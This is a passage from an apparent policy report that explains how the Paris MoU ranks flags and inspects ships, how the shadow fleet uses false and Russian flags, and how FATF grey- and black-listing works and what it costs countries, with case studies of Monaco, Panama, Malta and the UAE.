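This ship is high risk because it flies the Comoros flag, and the same ship and crew would be standard risk under Panama's. To qualify as low risk, the ship would need a white-listed flag with an IMO audit, a high-performing classification society and manager, no detentions in the past three years and no more than five deficiencies in any inspection.

Inspectors may board a high-risk ship five months after its last inspection in the region, and must do so after six. The window is 10 to 12 months for a standard-risk ship and 24 to 36 months for a low-risk one. Some events make an inspection compulsory at any time, such as a collision on the way to port or a classification society's withdrawal of the ship's class for safety reasons. The authority may also inspect a ship after a complaint from the crew or a report from a harbor pilot.

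Suppose the bulk carrier arrives in Britain seven months after its last inspection. Inspectors have to board it. If it flew Panama's flag, it would not yet be due for inspection, and they would normally leave it alone. The UK's Maritime and Coastguard Agency sets out the next steps in *The Merchant Shipping (Port State Control) Regulations 2025* (2025). An inspector checks the certificates, confirms the crew has fixed any faults from the previous inspection and looks over the bridge, deck, engine room, living quarters and galley. If there are good reasons to think the ship falls short of the treaties, the inspector examines it in more detail. This ship gets an expanded inspection, the most thorough kind, because it is high risk and also because it is a bulk carrier more than 12 years old. It has to stay in port until the inspection is over.

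Under the memorandum, inspectors must have no commercial interest in the port or the ship and must not work for a classification society. Unlike the surveyors who issued the ship's certificates, they do not depend on its owner for business.

The inspector records each breach as a deficiency. According to the Paris MoU, inspectors recorded 51,797 deficiencies in 2025, of which only about one in eleven was serious enough to justify detaining the ship. Fire safety accounted for 17% of the deficiencies. Inspectors also check employment contracts and pay. In a campaign on crew wages in late 2024, they detained 30 of 3,863 ships over wages or contracts.

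Say the bulk carrier has a lifeboat that the crew cannot launch. This is clearly hazardous, so the inspector detains the ship. The agency notifies the flag state and the organization that issued the relevant certificate. The ship's name, its manager, its classification society and the reasons for the detention go on a public list. The owner pays for the repair, the inspection and any return visit, and the ship can leave once the hazard is gone and the bill is paid. An appeal does not suspend the detention, and an owner who wants compensation for undue delay has to prove that the delay was undue.

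If the port cannot do the repair, the agency may let the ship sail to the nearest suitable yard. If the ship does not arrive there, it is banned from every port in the region until its owner shows that it meets the rules. The Paris MoU calls such a ban refusal of access. The other ground for a ban is repeated detention, which has led to bans since 2003, according to the amendment history on i-law. A ship is banned after its third detention within 36 months if its flag is on the Paris MoU's black list, or within 24 months if its flag is on the grey list.

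The first ban for repeated detention lasts at least three months and the second at least twelve. If inspectors detain the ship again, it receives a third ban. They can lift this ban after two years only if the ship has an approved classification society, a high-performing manager and a flag on neither the black nor the grey list. Otherwise the ban becomes permanent. Selling the ship or changing its flag does not end the ban, because the ban stays with the ship, which keeps its IMO number for life.

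### The flag-ranking formula

A ship's flag can add up to two points to its risk score, so a lot depends on how the Paris MoU ranks flags. It counts inspections and detentions over three calendar years and ranks every flag with at least 30 inspections. Let N be the number of inspections and p the detention rate that the Paris MoU's committee has chosen as its yardstick, 7%. A flag whose ships really deserved detention 7% of the time would have about Np detentions, but chance would push the actual number up or down. The formula allows for this by setting two limits:

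Black limit = Np + 0.5 + z√(Np(1 − p))

White limit = Np − 0.5 − z√(Np(1 − p))

The square root is the standard deviation of the number of detentions, a measure of how far chance usually moves it. Multiplying it by z = 1.645 makes the margin wide enough that a flag with a true rate of 7% would exceed the black limit only about 5% of the time. The 0.5 is a small correction for the fact that detentions come in whole numbers. Flags above the black limit go on the black list, flags below the white limit go on the white list, and the rest go on the grey list.

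| | Panama | Comoros |
|---|---|---|
| Inspections, 2023–2025 (N) | 5,731 | 254 |
| Detentions expected at 7% (Np) | 401.2 | 17.8 |
| Margin for chance, z√(Np(1 − p)) | 31.8 | 6.7 |
| White limit | 369 | 11 |
| Black limit | 433 | 25 |
| Actual detentions | 338 | 59 |
| List | White | Black |

Panama had 31 fewer detentions than its white limit, while the Comoros had more than twice as many as its black limit. The Paris MoU grades flags on the black list by raising the yardstick in steps of three percentage points and repeating the calculation. The Comoros would still be at the black limit with a yardstick of 19%, so it falls in the worst of the four grades, "very high risk."

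The formula is good at separating poor performance from bad luck, but its standard is lenient. The Paris MoU describes white-listed flags as significantly better than average, yet Panama is on the white list with a detention rate of 5.9% over these three years, almost one and a half times the 4.0% average for all inspections. Small flags, by contrast, can miss the white list despite a low detention rate. India is on the grey list even though inspectors detained Indian ships in only one of 45 inspections (2.2%), because 45 inspections are too few to rule out luck.

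Both oddities should shrink when a new method replaces the three colors with high, medium and low performance. The current lists expire on July 6, 2027, according to the Paris MoU's *White, Grey and Black List*, and amended EU rules on port inspections apply from the same date. The Paris MoU has published the details for classification societies in its *Information on new RO performance calculation* and says the method is consistent with the one for flags. A society will be a high performer if its detention rate is below the overall average, a medium performer if it is at or above the average but less than twice as high, and a low performer if it is at least twice the average. Societies with few inspections will have separate criteria, so that a single detention does not put them in the lowest group.

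If flags get the same thresholds, Panama and Liberia (4.4%) would drop to medium on the 2023–2025 figures, and the Marshall Islands (3.2%) would stay in the top group. That would matter for the two largest registries, especially if only ships under top-group flags can be low risk. A relative standard has its own drawback, though, because the average falls when every flag improves, and some flags will still be worse than average.

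### What a flag's rank changes

A black-listed flag is expensive for a shipowner who trades with Europe. In the bulk carrier's case, it doubles inspections and makes a ban easier to trigger. An inspection can delay the ship and a detention can mean a missed cargo, so owners of well-run ships have a reason to pay for a better flag.

Extra inspections do not by themselves worsen a flag's rank, because the formula compares detentions with inspections. But inspectors check a ship in poor condition more often than a good one, so it counts more heavily in its flag's record. A registry can improve its record quickly by removing a few bad ships.

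Some registries pay attention to their ranking. Sierra Leone's registry publicized its latest position on the Paris MoU's grey list and pointed out that four fewer detentions would have put it on the white list, according to Ship Management International's *Sierra Leone Flag moves closer to Paris MoU White List*. Panama dropped from the white list to the grey list in 2023 and was still there in July 2024, according to Kaikoumu's *The Paris MoU Committee approved at its 57th meeting the 2023 inspection* results (2024). It later adopted stricter age limits and returned to the white list. This sequence suggests that the ranking mattered, though Panama was also under pressure over tankers that broke sanctions. The Comoros seems unmoved, with a detention rate of about 24% in both 2024 and 2025.

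A flag's rank also depends on which of its ships visit the region. In the Paris MoU's region, Sierra Leone had 10 detentions in 172 inspections, or 5.8%. Under the Tokyo MoU, the equivalent agreement for Asia and the Pacific, it had 163 detentions in 1,197 inspections, or 13.6%, which put it in the lowest group on the Tokyo MoU's *Flag Performance List*. Part of the gap may exist because inspectors are stricter in one region than the other, but the fleets also differ, and most Sierra Leonean ships that are inspected are inspected in Asia. A European inspector who relied only on the Paris MoU's list would judge the registry too favorably.

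### Do inspections make ships safer?

In 2025 the Paris MoU's members carried out 16,474 inspections and found deficiencies in 60% of them. They detained ships in 688 inspections (4.18%) and issued 19 bans, up from 15 in 2024 and 11 in 2023. General cargo ships accounted for a quarter of the inspections and 41% of the detentions. Of the 45 bans over the three years, 33 followed repeated detentions and 11 followed a failure to call at a repair yard. Panama's ships received seven bans and Cameroon's six, although inspectors examined Panamanian ships about 40 times as often.

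The detention rate has risen from 2.99% in 2019, but the European Union's *Directive amending Directive 2009/16/EC on port State control* (2024) states that ships calling at EU ports had become safer over the previous decade. Neither the detention rate nor the number of deficiencies can show whether ships are getting safer, because inspectors choose riskier ships and their priorities change. In autumn 2025, for instance, they ran a campaign on ballast water, which ships take on for stability and which can carry invasive species. Deficiencies in that category rose from 965 in 2024 to 1,591 in 2025, most likely because inspectors were looking harder. The campaign did find a real problem. The Paris MoU (2026) reported that ships generally had the right plans and certificates, but often the equipment did not work properly or the crew did not know how to use it.

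*On the effectiveness of port state control inspections* (Cariou, Mejia and Wolff, 2008) tests whether inspections cause improvement by following individual ships over time, using 4,080 inspections by the Swedish maritime authority between 1996 and 2001. Among ships inspected more than once, the estimated number of deficiencies was 63% lower at the next inspection. This is strong evidence that owners fix what inspectors find. It probably overstates the lasting effect, because a ship with an unusually bad result tends to do better next time anyway, and some of the worst ships may never have returned to Sweden.

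Accidents are a better test of whether inspections work than deficiencies are, because a shipowner can learn to pass inspections without making the ship much safer. In *Econometric analysis on the effect of port state control inspections on the probability of casualty*, Knapp and Franses (2007) linked about 184,000 inspections from several regions between 1999 and 2004 to accident records. They estimated that each inspection lowered a ship's probability of a very serious casualty, such as a sinking or a death, by about 5%. Because inspectors pick dangerous ships, simply comparing inspected ships with others would make inspection look harmful, so the model adjusts for age, type, flag and other recorded differences. If inspectors also chose ships for signs of danger that the model leaves out, the true benefit would be larger than the estimate.

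In *Estimated incident cost savings in shipping due to inspections*, Knapp, Bijwaard and Heij (2011) estimated how much money inspections save by reducing the risk of a ship's total loss. They used data on about half a million ship arrivals from 2002 to 2007, including inspections by the U.S. and Australian authorities and by private companies that vet ships for cargo owners. They estimated how much longer a ship survived without a total loss after an inspection, then multiplied the reduction in risk by the cost of such a loss. An official inspection saved an average of $70,000 to $190,000, far more than it cost. The median saving was only $20,000 to $45,000, because a small number of risky ships accounted for much of the benefit.

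That finding makes the choice of ships very important. In *Ship inspection strategies* (Heij, Bijwaard and Knapp, 2011), the same three researchers compared rules for selecting ships and found that authorities could prevent more losses with the same effort if they considered each ship's estimated risk of a future accident. A ship that is likely to fail an inspection is not always likely to sink, but the two are related. In *Predictive power of inspection outcomes for future shipping accidents* (2018), Heij and Knapp combined deficiencies from around the world into a single score. Ships with above-average scores were about six times as likely as the others to be a total loss later, but only 1.3 times as likely to have a minor accident.

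Together, these studies are good evidence that inspecting a ship makes it safer. They do not test whether ranking flags makes registries stricter, and the evidence that it does comes mostly from cases like Panama's. They also provide little evidence about ships that inspectors never see.

### Tankers that stay away

The shadow fleet is a large group of tankers, mostly old and with obscure owners, that carry oil from countries under sanctions, above all Russia. A typical voyage starts at a Russian port on the Baltic, passes through the Danish straits and the English Channel, and ends in India or China. The tanker sails close to several Paris MoU members but never enters their ports, so it avoids their inspections. The Paris MoU's committee acknowledged this limit in May 2026, when it called for more international cooperation on ships that deliberately avoid its members' ports. India and China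 also inspect foreign ships, but port inspectors enforce treaties on safety, pollution and labor rather than sanctions, and neither country applies Western sanctions on Russian oil.

The European rankings hardly cover the flags these tankers fly. Equatorial Guinea recently overtook Oman as the shadow fleet's third-largest flag, according to the November edition of KSE Institute's *Russian Shadow Fleet Tracker* (2026). Neither country appears in the Paris MoU's inspection figures for 2025. Gambia appears there with eight inspections and no detentions, but it has the worst record of any flag on the Tokyo MoU's list.

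When a registry removes a tanker because of sanctions, the owner can move it to another registry, a practice known as flag-hopping. If no registry will take it, the owner can falsely claim a flag. Some owners use forged certificates, and others buy papers from a fake registry, often a website set up in a country's name without its knowledge. The Democratic Republic of the Congo first brought the problem to the IMO in 2017, after finding about 73 ships fraudulently using its flag, according to the IMO's *Legal Committee work on fraudulent registration of ships*. Later cases involved Fiji, Samoa, Nauru and others. When a country confirms that a ship is not on its register, the IMO's public database now marks it as falsely flagged.

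By spring 2026 the IMO had counted 529 falsely flagged ships, and criminals had misused the flags of nearly 40 countries, according to The Maritime Executive's *IMO passes major reform of ship registration process*. Marine Insight's *IMO Identifies 529 False-Flagged Ships Ahead Of Key Legal Sub-Committee Meeting* reports that no classification society covered 356 of them, so probably nobody independent was checking their hulls or engines. The total had reached 587 by December. The maritime data company Windward has identified 20 fraudulent registries, according to Riviera's *New guidelines on ship registration aim to cut fraudulent registration*.

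A false flag keeps a ship out of reach of any flag state, but it also removes the ship's legal protection. Under article 110 of UNCLOS, a warship may board a vessel on the high seas if there are reasonable grounds to suspect that the vessel has no nationality. In April 2025 Estonia stopped a tanker called the Kiwala, which was sailing to a Russian port without a valid flag. Inspectors found about 40 deficiencies and held it for two weeks. In September the same tanker, now called the Boracay and claiming the flag of Benin, was off the French coast. French forces boarded it and prosecutors opened a case against its captain, but the tanker sailed again within a week.

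Governments became more forceful after that. The U.S. campaign against tankers carrying Venezuelan oil began in December 2025. During one pursuit, the Bella 1 took the Russian flag and a new name, the Marinera, but U.S. forces seized it in January 2026. In June the British navy seized the Smyrtos in the English Channel on suspicion that its Cameroonian flag was false. Windward figures in FleetLeaks' *Russia's Shadow Fleet Evolves Amid Sanctions* (2026) then showed no falsely flagged tankers loading Russian oil over two months.

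FleetLeaks' *Russia's Shadow Fleet Expands Under Own Flag* (2026) reports a large drop rather than a complete stop, with the number of shadow tankers under false flags falling from 120 to 48 in a year. The two counts may differ because a tanker can sail under a false flag without loading Russian oil in a given month. The IMO's worldwide total rose over much of the same period, so false flags must have become more common elsewhere.

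In April 2026 the IMO's legal committee also approved the registration guidelines it had been drafting, which advise registries on how to verify documents, record true owners and supervise the registration process. The guidelines could make it harder to get a forged document past a real registry, but a fake registry will ignore them. In May the Paris MoU's committee produced guidance for inspectors who suspect that a ship's registration is fraudulent, though this helps only if the ship comes into port.

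Many owners responded by moving their ships to the Russian flag, which European navies are much more reluctant to challenge. The Centre for Research on Energy and Clean Air counted 107 tankers that joined Russia's register between January 2025 and June 2026, most of them already under sanctions. They enlarged the register by 36%, according to The Insider's *More than 100 “shadow fleet” oil tankers have switched to the Russian flag* (2026). Another 86 ships with links to the shadow fleet followed between July and early October, according to Lloyd's List Intelligence data in FleetLeaks' *Russia Absorbs Shadow Fleet Tankers at Record Pace* (2026). By September, ships under the Russian flag carried 36% of the oil the shadow fleet delivered, more than ships under any other flag.

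On September 19 and 20, a large group of tankers carrying Russian oil passed through the English Channel. The Robert Lansing Institute's *Russian Flag as a Shield* (2026) interprets this as part of Moscow's response to the boardings. Russian warships have also begun to escort some tankers. Oil shipments have continued, and in September tankers under sanctions carried 67% of Russia's seaborne crude.

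The boardings led many tankers that had no real flag state to register in Russia, which now has the duties of a flag state under article 94. But if a European government reports an unsafe tanker and Russia gives no useful answer, that government has few peaceful ways to press Russia to act unless the tanker enters a port where inspectors are willing to detain it.

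## How the Financial Action Task Force lists a country and what the listing does

A port inspector can pressure a flag state only through the ships that enter port. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) examines the government itself, and when it lists a country, foreign banks may become more careful with everyone who does business there. Of the four conditions for making a state answerable, the FATF contributes most to outside checks and consequences.

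### From 16 members to some 200 jurisdictions

The leaders of the G7 countries created the FATF at their Paris summit in July 1989, mainly to deal with drug profits. Its first 16 members were the G7 countries, the European Commission and eight other wealthy countries. In April 1990 it published 40 recommendations, including that countries make money laundering a crime and require banks to identify their customers, keep records and report suspicious transactions. The know-your-customer checks that governments now discuss for data centers are modeled on these rules for banks. The FATF later extended its work to the financing of terrorism and weapons of mass destruction.

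The FATF has no founding treaty. Ministers of the member governments set its mandate, and the members decide by consensus. A recommendation has legal force only where a country has written it into law, as most countries have. Governments outside the FATF formed similar regional bodies, and every country that joins one promises to follow the recommendations and to let foreign officials evaluate it. In 2002 the IMF and the World Bank agreed to use the FATF's evaluation method in their own work, and in 2005 the UN Security Council urged all UN members to apply the recommendations.

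The FATF now has 38 countries and two regional organizations as members, and its wider network covers more than 200 jurisdictions, according to FATF (2026). These jurisdictions include territories with their own financial laws, such as the British Virgin Islands. *Understanding the FATF* (2026), a guide for the financial industry from the Institute for Financial Integrity, explains that the FATF cannot enforce its recommendations, but many governments and banks treat them as practically binding.

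### The blacklist of 2000

The recommendations also spread because the FATF threatened countries that ignored them. In February 2000 it adopted 25 criteria for identifying harmful rules, such as bank secrecy that blocked foreign investigators. That June it named 15 "non-cooperative countries or territories," and in 2001 it added eight more. The first list included Panama, the Bahamas and the Marshall Islands, which all had large open ship registries. It also included Nauru, where hundreds of banks existed only on paper.

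If a listed country did nothing, the FATF could ask its members to take countermeasures, such as restricting business with the country's banks. The Philippines amended its law in March 2003, days before a deadline for countermeasures. Panama and the Bahamas had left the list within a year, and the last country, Myanmar, left in October 2006.

The FATF considers this program a success because every listed country reformed. But all 23 were nonmembers when the FATF listed them, and it had not first fully evaluated how their controls worked. The common evaluation method of 2002 partly addressed these objections by letting assessors apply the same test to members and nonmembers. After the financial crisis of 2008, the G20 asked the FATF to revive its reviews. Since 2010 it has again listed countries regularly, now mostly based on mutual evaluations.

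### How the FATF grades a country

The FATF updates two lists each February, June and October. The black list, officially "High-Risk Jurisdictions subject to a Call for Action," is for countries with serious gaps in their controls, and the FATF asks all governments to take precautions against those countries. The grey list, officially "Jurisdictions under Increased Monitoring," is for countries that have agreed to fix their gaps by set dates. A country that refuses to commit to fixing its gaps, or stops making progress, risks moving to the black list.

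Both lists depend largely on mutual evaluations. In each one, a team of officials from other countries studies a country's laws, visits it and gives it two sets of grades. The first set covers technical compliance, meaning how fully the country's laws and institutions meet each of the 40 recommendations. The grades are compliant, largely compliant, partially compliant and non-compliant. The second set covers effectiveness, measured by 11 outcomes, such as whether prosecutors pursue money launderers and courts confiscate the proceeds. These grades are high, substantial, moderate and low.

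A country can do well on one set and badly on the other. For instance, it may have a strict law requiring companies to register their true owners, but a register full of false names. The FATF began grading outcomes in 2013, after many countries had passed the recommended laws but hardly used them.

The FATF's *High-risk and other monitored jurisdictions* gives the thresholds of the fourth round of evaluations, which put most of the current countries on the FATF grey list. A country went to the FATF's review group if it had any of these results:

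- It was non-compliant or only partially compliant with at least 20 of the 40 recommendations.
- It had those grades on at least three of six core recommendations, which include making money laundering a crime, checking customers and reporting suspicious transactions.
- Its effectiveness was low or moderate on at least nine of the 11 outcomes, and low on at least two.
- Its effectiveness was low on at least six outcomes.

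A country could also enter the review if it did not let the FATF publish its evaluation promptly, or if a member nominated it over a specific risk.

### Monaco's path onto the list and off it

Monaco has a large private banking industry, expensive real estate and many rich foreign residents. MONEYVAL, the Council of Europe's regional body, adopted its evaluation of Monaco in December 2022. The results were poor enough to send it to the review group.

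A country in this position normally has a one-year observation period to fix its worst problems before the FATF decides whether to list it. Monaco used the time to pass new laws and create a single authority that receives reports of suspicious transactions and supervises the firms that must file them. The FATF acknowledged significant progress but listed Monaco in June 2024. The government made what the FATF calls a high-level political commitment to an action plan.

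The plan had six parts, and most of them called for results rather than laws. Monaco had to do more of the following:

- study its exposure to money from tax fraud committed abroad
- ask other countries to find and seize criminal assets
- penalize firms that broke the rules on laundering or company ownership
- staff its financial intelligence unit, the office that analyzes suspicious transactions
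- speed up its courts and impose sentences that deter money laundering
- seize property that investigators suspect of coming from crime

Monaco then reported to the FATF on a fixed timetable. The Government of Monaco's *Anti-money laundering* (2025) announced that the FATF had adopted Monaco's second progress report in October 2025. In June 2026 the FATF (2026) decided that Monaco had substantially completed the plan and should have an on-site visit. The visitors have to confirm that the government has begun to apply the reforms and still has the political will to sustain them. On October 30, 2026, the FATF removed Monaco from the list after 28 months.

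After leaving the grey list, Monaco stays on the European Union's separate list of high-risk countries until the European Commission formally decides otherwise, as Brodie (2026) reported in *Monaco finally exits FATF Grey List in major victory for Principality*. MONEYVAL will also continue to follow Monaco's progress.

Monaco left the list fairly quickly. Countries typically take two to five years to get off it, according to a 2023 overview by U4, an anti-corruption research center in Norway. Haiti has been on the list since June 2021 and Cameroon since June 2023, and both have missed all their deadlines. In June 2026 the FATF only encouraged them to keep working.

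### Which countries the FATF reviews now

The FATF does not review every country with poor grades. In the fourth round it gave priority to those with at least $5 billion in financial assets. The FATF (2024) changed the criteria for the fifth round, which began that year. A country that meets the threshold for referral now has priority if at least one of these is true:

- It is a member of the FATF.
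- The World Bank classifies it as high-income, and it has more than two banks.
- Its financial sector has more than $10 billion in assets, measured by broad money (roughly, cash and bank deposits).

The FATF does not prioritize the UN's least developed countries for review, even above $10 billion, unless it agrees that they pose a significant risk. If it reviews one of them, it can allow two years for observation instead of one. The FATF expects these changes to halve the number of low-capacity countries it lists in this round. It also intends to evaluate countries every six years (FATF, 2022), so evaluators should notice sooner if a government has let its reforms lapse.

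The changes will take years to affect the list. At its June 2026 meeting, the FATF added Iraq and Bosnia and Herzegovina because of evaluations from late 2024, and it adopted the new round's reports on Canada and Türkiye only at that meeting. Inspection teams were due in the United States, China, the United Arab Emirates and several other countries during 2026, according to the Institute for Financial Integrity.

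In October 2026 the FATF removed Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Monaco from its grey list. *Jurisdictions under Increased Monitoring* (2026) had named 22 jurisdictions in June, so 18 remain, including Vietnam, Kenya, Kuwait and the British Virgin Islands. According to *International cooperation* (2026), a summary by Finland's financial regulator, FIN-FSA, the FATF also warned Vietnam, listed since 2023, that it would consider next steps if it saw no tangible improvement by the next meeting.

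The black list still consists of North Korea, Iran and Myanmar. The FATF asks countries to end correspondent relationships with North Korean banks, close those banks' branches and limit dealings with North Koreans. It also asks for countermeasures against Iran, such as barring Iranian banks from opening branches. For Myanmar, it asks only for enhanced due diligence, which means closer checks on customers and transactions.

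### Why a listing can cost money without sanctions

The FATF states that it "does not call for the application of enhanced due diligence measures" to countries on its grey list, and that its standards do not envisage cutting off whole classes of customers. It only encourages countries to take the information in the list into account when they assess risk.

Banks have their own reasons to go further. A small bank in Kenya that wants to send or receive dollars usually needs an account at a large foreign bank, called its correspondent. The correspondent earns modest fees from this account but can face an enormous penalty if criminals use it. In 2012, HSBC agreed to pay the U.S. government $1.9 billion, partly for letting Mexican drug cartels launder money. When the FATF lists a country, correspondents may ask that country's banks for more documents, charge them more, or close their accounts,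 a step bankers call de-risking. U4 reports that extra checks by foreign banks delayed payments after the FATF listed Mauritius in 2020.

Regulators add to the pressure. The U.S. Treasury's financial crimes office tells American banks about every change to the lists and asks them to consider the FATF's position when they review their policies, according to Newsroom America's *FATF Removes Four Countries From Increased Monitoring List* (2026). The EU goes further and usually adds countries on the FATF grey list to its own list, which obliges European banks to apply enhanced due diligence. British rules did much the same in 2023. Several governments have therefore required their own banks to make enhanced checks, even though they jointly declare that none are necessary.

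Lenders to governments also watch the list, so a country that depends heavily on foreign lenders cannot easily ignore it. Pakistan was on the list when it negotiated a $6 billion program with the IMF, and the IMF made removal one of the program's conditions, according to U4. The IMF's representative in Pakistan warned that failing to get off the list would put the program at risk.

A shipowner can escape the Paris MoU's black list by choosing another flag, but a Kenyan exporter cannot easily move to another country when the FATF lists Kenya. This may give the FATF more influence over a government than a port authority has over a flag state, because a listing also harms voters and local firms, most of whom have not laundered money.

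### What the studies found

*The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (Kida and Paetzold, 2021), an IMF working paper, gives the best-known estimate of the cost of listing. It covers 89 emerging and developing countries from 2000 to 2017. Because many things affect capital flows, Kida and Paetzold used lasso, a machine-learning method that selects the most useful variables from a long list, and then estimated how inflows changed when a country was listed. Total inflows fell by an average of 7.6% of GDP. In separate estimates, direct investment fell by 3.0% of GDP, purchases of shares and bonds by 2.9%, and other inflows, such as bank loans, by 3.6%.

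These numbers are surprisingly large. Many developing countries do not receive much more than 7.6% of GDP in foreign capital in a normal year, so a loss of that size should be visible in their national accounts without any machine learning. But Mariani and Nel (2022), who studied listings between 2010 and 2022 to predict the effect on South Africa, found no contraction of capital flows in Uganda, Ethiopia or Tunisia after those countries were listed. They expected the effect on South Africa to be small.

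Studies of bank lending disagree in a similar way. In *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (2019), the political scientist Julia Morse examined what banks in 39 countries owed to banks abroad. Ten of the countries had been listed, and listing appeared to reduce these liabilities by about 15%. Her later estimates ranged from 10.6% to 12.8%. But when Case-Ruchala and Nance (2020) ran her earlier model on a wider set of countries, the effect disappeared. They argued that it had depended on which countries she included. Balakina and colleagues (2017) studied 126 countries from 1996 to 2014 and also found no sign that listing drove capital away.

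Payments data are more detailed. Collin, Cook and Soramäki (2016) used monthly counts of payment messages on SWIFT, the network through which banks send each other instructions, from January 2004 to August 2014. After a listing, the number of payments a country received from abroad fell by up to 10%, while the number it sent did not change. The decline was larger for payments from other countries with weak controls, which would be surprising if cautious banks in New York or London had caused it. One possible explanation is that criminals rerouted some illicit payments, which would make the drop a success. The data cannot show whether this happened, because they count messages without recording what the payments were for.

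A later panel study covered 177 countries from 2000 to 2020, with 3,540 annual observations. It compared each country with itself before, during and after its time on the list, and treated periods separately because the FATF had changed how it described listed countries. Between 2010 and 2015, when the FATF used several lists with harsher labels, listing coincided with a fall in local stock market value. After 2016, when the FATF began to emphasize that listed countries were cooperating, the signs of market damage were weaker. Development aid and World Bank loans still tended to fall when a country was listed and stayed lower after it left. Economic growth was also slower while countries carried out their reforms and after they left the list.

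The panel's designers describe all these results as correlations, and the same caution applies to the other studies. A government with corrupt courts is likely to do badly in an evaluation and also to lose investors for reasons unrelated to the FATF. A study that measures from the day of the listing may also miss part of the effect, because the evaluation is public a year or more earlier and banks may react to it then. Annual data can also hide a brief shock.

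In her doctoral research, Morse tried to avoid the first problem by comparing countries just above and just below the threshold for review. These countries should be much alike except for their chance of being listed. This design is better, but too few countries lie near the threshold for precise estimates.

There is better evidence that governments act when the FATF threatens them. Morse found that listed countries made terrorist financing a crime sooner than comparable countries that were not listed. The FATF listed Thailand, one of her cases, in 2010 and moved it to a harsher list in February 2012. Thailand had new laws in place a year later and left the process in June 2013. South Africa's government set aside 14 billion rand (about $740 million at the time) for agencies that fight financial crime as it tried to avoid being listed. It had to decide without knowing how much harm a listing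 would do. The head of a South African business group expected a long stay on the list to cost up to 3% of GDP, while the ratings agency S&P expected a "muted" effect on the banks.

The threat of a listing therefore seems to work even though its average cost is uncertain. A modest chance of losing correspondent banks or an IMF loan is reason enough for a finance minister to act, even one who doubts the IMF paper's 7.6% estimate. The threat could become less effective if governments see more countries go through a listing without visible harm.

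### Panama, Malta and the United Arab Emirates

Panama and Malta have large ship registries and financial sectors. The United Arab Emirates (UAE) has become a major host of AI data centers.

| Country | On the FATF grey list | Months | Main faults to fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panama | June 2014 – February 2016 | 20 | Gaps in basic laws, unsupervised lawyers and company agents |
| Panama | June 2019 – October 2023 | 52 | Hidden company owners, few cases about foreign tax crime |
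| Malta | June 2021 – June 2022 | 12 | Inaccurate ownership records, weak pursuit of tax crime |
| UAE | March 2022 – February 2024 | 23 | Few prosecutions, little help for foreign investigators |

Panama has been on FATF lists three times, counting the blacklist of 2000. During its second listing it restricted bearer shares, which belong to whoever holds the paper certificate, and passed a broad law against money laundering. The FATF took it off the list in February 2016. About six weeks later newspapers published the Panama Papers, a leak of files from a Panamanian law firm that had set up more than 200,000 companies and other entities, many for clients who wanted to stay hidden. The files ended in 2015, so they mostly revealed conduct from before the reforms took effect, but they showed how much a new law would have to change in practice.

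The FATF listed Panama again in 2019. That year Panama made serious tax evasion a crime, and in 2020 it created a register of companies' true owners. The lawyers and agents who form the companies have to fill it in, and only the authorities can consult it. A list backed by banks thus achieved at least part of what critics of open ship registries had wanted from a treaty. Panama never went this far under the law of the sea, since a flag state can register a ship without establishing a genuine link to its owner.

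The listing's cost to Panama is hard to estimate. Because of the pandemic, the country's economy shrank by almost 18% in 2020 and grew by about 16% in 2021, and the effect of a listing can't be separated from swings that large. The costs also outlasted the listing, because Panama stayed on the EU's list until 2025.

Malta, an EU member, already had a poor reputation when the FATF listed it in 2021. In 2017 a car bomb had killed Daphne Caruana Galizia, a journalist who investigated corruption, and European regulators had closed a Maltese bank accused of laundering money. The short action plan required Malta to keep company ownership records accurate, penalize firms that gave false information, and use financial intelligence against tax evaders. Malta completed it in a year. Maltese businesses complained that foreign banks asked more questions and took longer, but the economy grew as tourists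 returned after the pandemic.

Malta, unlike Panama, also had the advantage of EU membership. The EU does not put its own members on its list of high-risk countries, so European banks had no legal duty to apply enhanced checks to Maltese customers. The same faults would have done more harm to a country outside the EU.

The UAE is the case most relevant to AI data centers and the one that fits the IMF estimate worst. After its evaluation in 2020, the government set up special courts for money laundering and a national office to coordinate its reforms. It also stepped up inspections of gold dealers and real estate agents, answered more requests from foreign investigators and imposed larger fines.

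In an economy worth about $500 billion a year, an average loss of direct investment (3% of GDP) would have been about $15 billion a year, but UNCTAD's figures show direct investment rising from about $21 billion in 2021 to $31 billion in 2023. Investors evidently did not regard the listing as a reason to stay away. Investment might still have risen faster without the listing, since oil prices were high and Russians were moving money to Dubai after the invasion of Ukraine.

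Abu Dhabi's largest AI projects began after the UAE left the list in February 2024, so its time on the list is little evidence of whether a listing would deter AI companies. Kenya's case suggests they might not be deterred. In May 2024, three months after the FATF listed Kenya, Microsoft and the Emirati company G42 announced plans for a $1 billion investment there that included a data center. Companies with that much money of their own depend less on local banks than an ordinary importer does. If this case is typical, listing a host state for weak money-laundering controls would do little to deter AI companies from operating there, whatever its effect on the rest of the economy.

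### Criticism of the FATF

As of October 2024, the FATF had reviewed 137 jurisdictions and publicly identified 112 of them, of which 85 had made the necessary reforms and left the process, according to *"Black and grey" lists*, a page by SAMIFIN, Madagascar's financial intelligence unit. The FATF itself decides whether a country has reformed enough to leave.

Critics say that much of this is compliance on paper. Uganda passed a series of laws after the FATF listed it, and came off the list in November 2017. The FATF listed it again in February 2020, after a new evaluation rated it non-compliant with 21 of the 40 recommendations. Supporters can answer that the FATF did catch the problem, and that grading outcomes makes it harder for a country to get by on new laws alone. Monaco's action plan supports them, since its goals included more seizures and penalties. But a government can raise those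 numbers by pursuing many small cases and leaving the powerful alone.

The clearest evidence about practice comes from an experiment described in *Global Shell Games* (2014). Findley, Nielson and Sharman posed as consultants who wanted to set up an untraceable company, and sent more than 7,000 emails to some 3,700 firms that form companies, in about 180 countries. In nearly half of the replies, the firms did not ask for proper identification, and in about a fifth they asked for none at all. Telling firms about the international standards made no clear difference to how carefully they checked.

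Firms in tax havens did better in this experiment than firms in rich countries, including the United States. Tax havens had been the main targets of blacklists, so the result is some evidence that outside pressure works, though it reflects badly on the countries that applied it. The result also matters for data centers, because a law that requires operators to identify their customers will not ensure that they do.

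Poor countries bear much of the burden of listing. Collin and his co-authors found listing rates of up to 40% among countries with a GDP per person below $20,000. AML Intelligence, a trade news service, attributes this partly to weaker results among countries that belong only to a regional body. In the fourth round of evaluations, 14% of them achieved a high or substantial level of effectiveness, compared with 43% of FATF members. It adds that the few officials who could carry out the reforms spend much of their time writing reports about them. Senegal found it hard to complete a plan designed around banks because people there use cash for most purchases and the state had little money to train staff.

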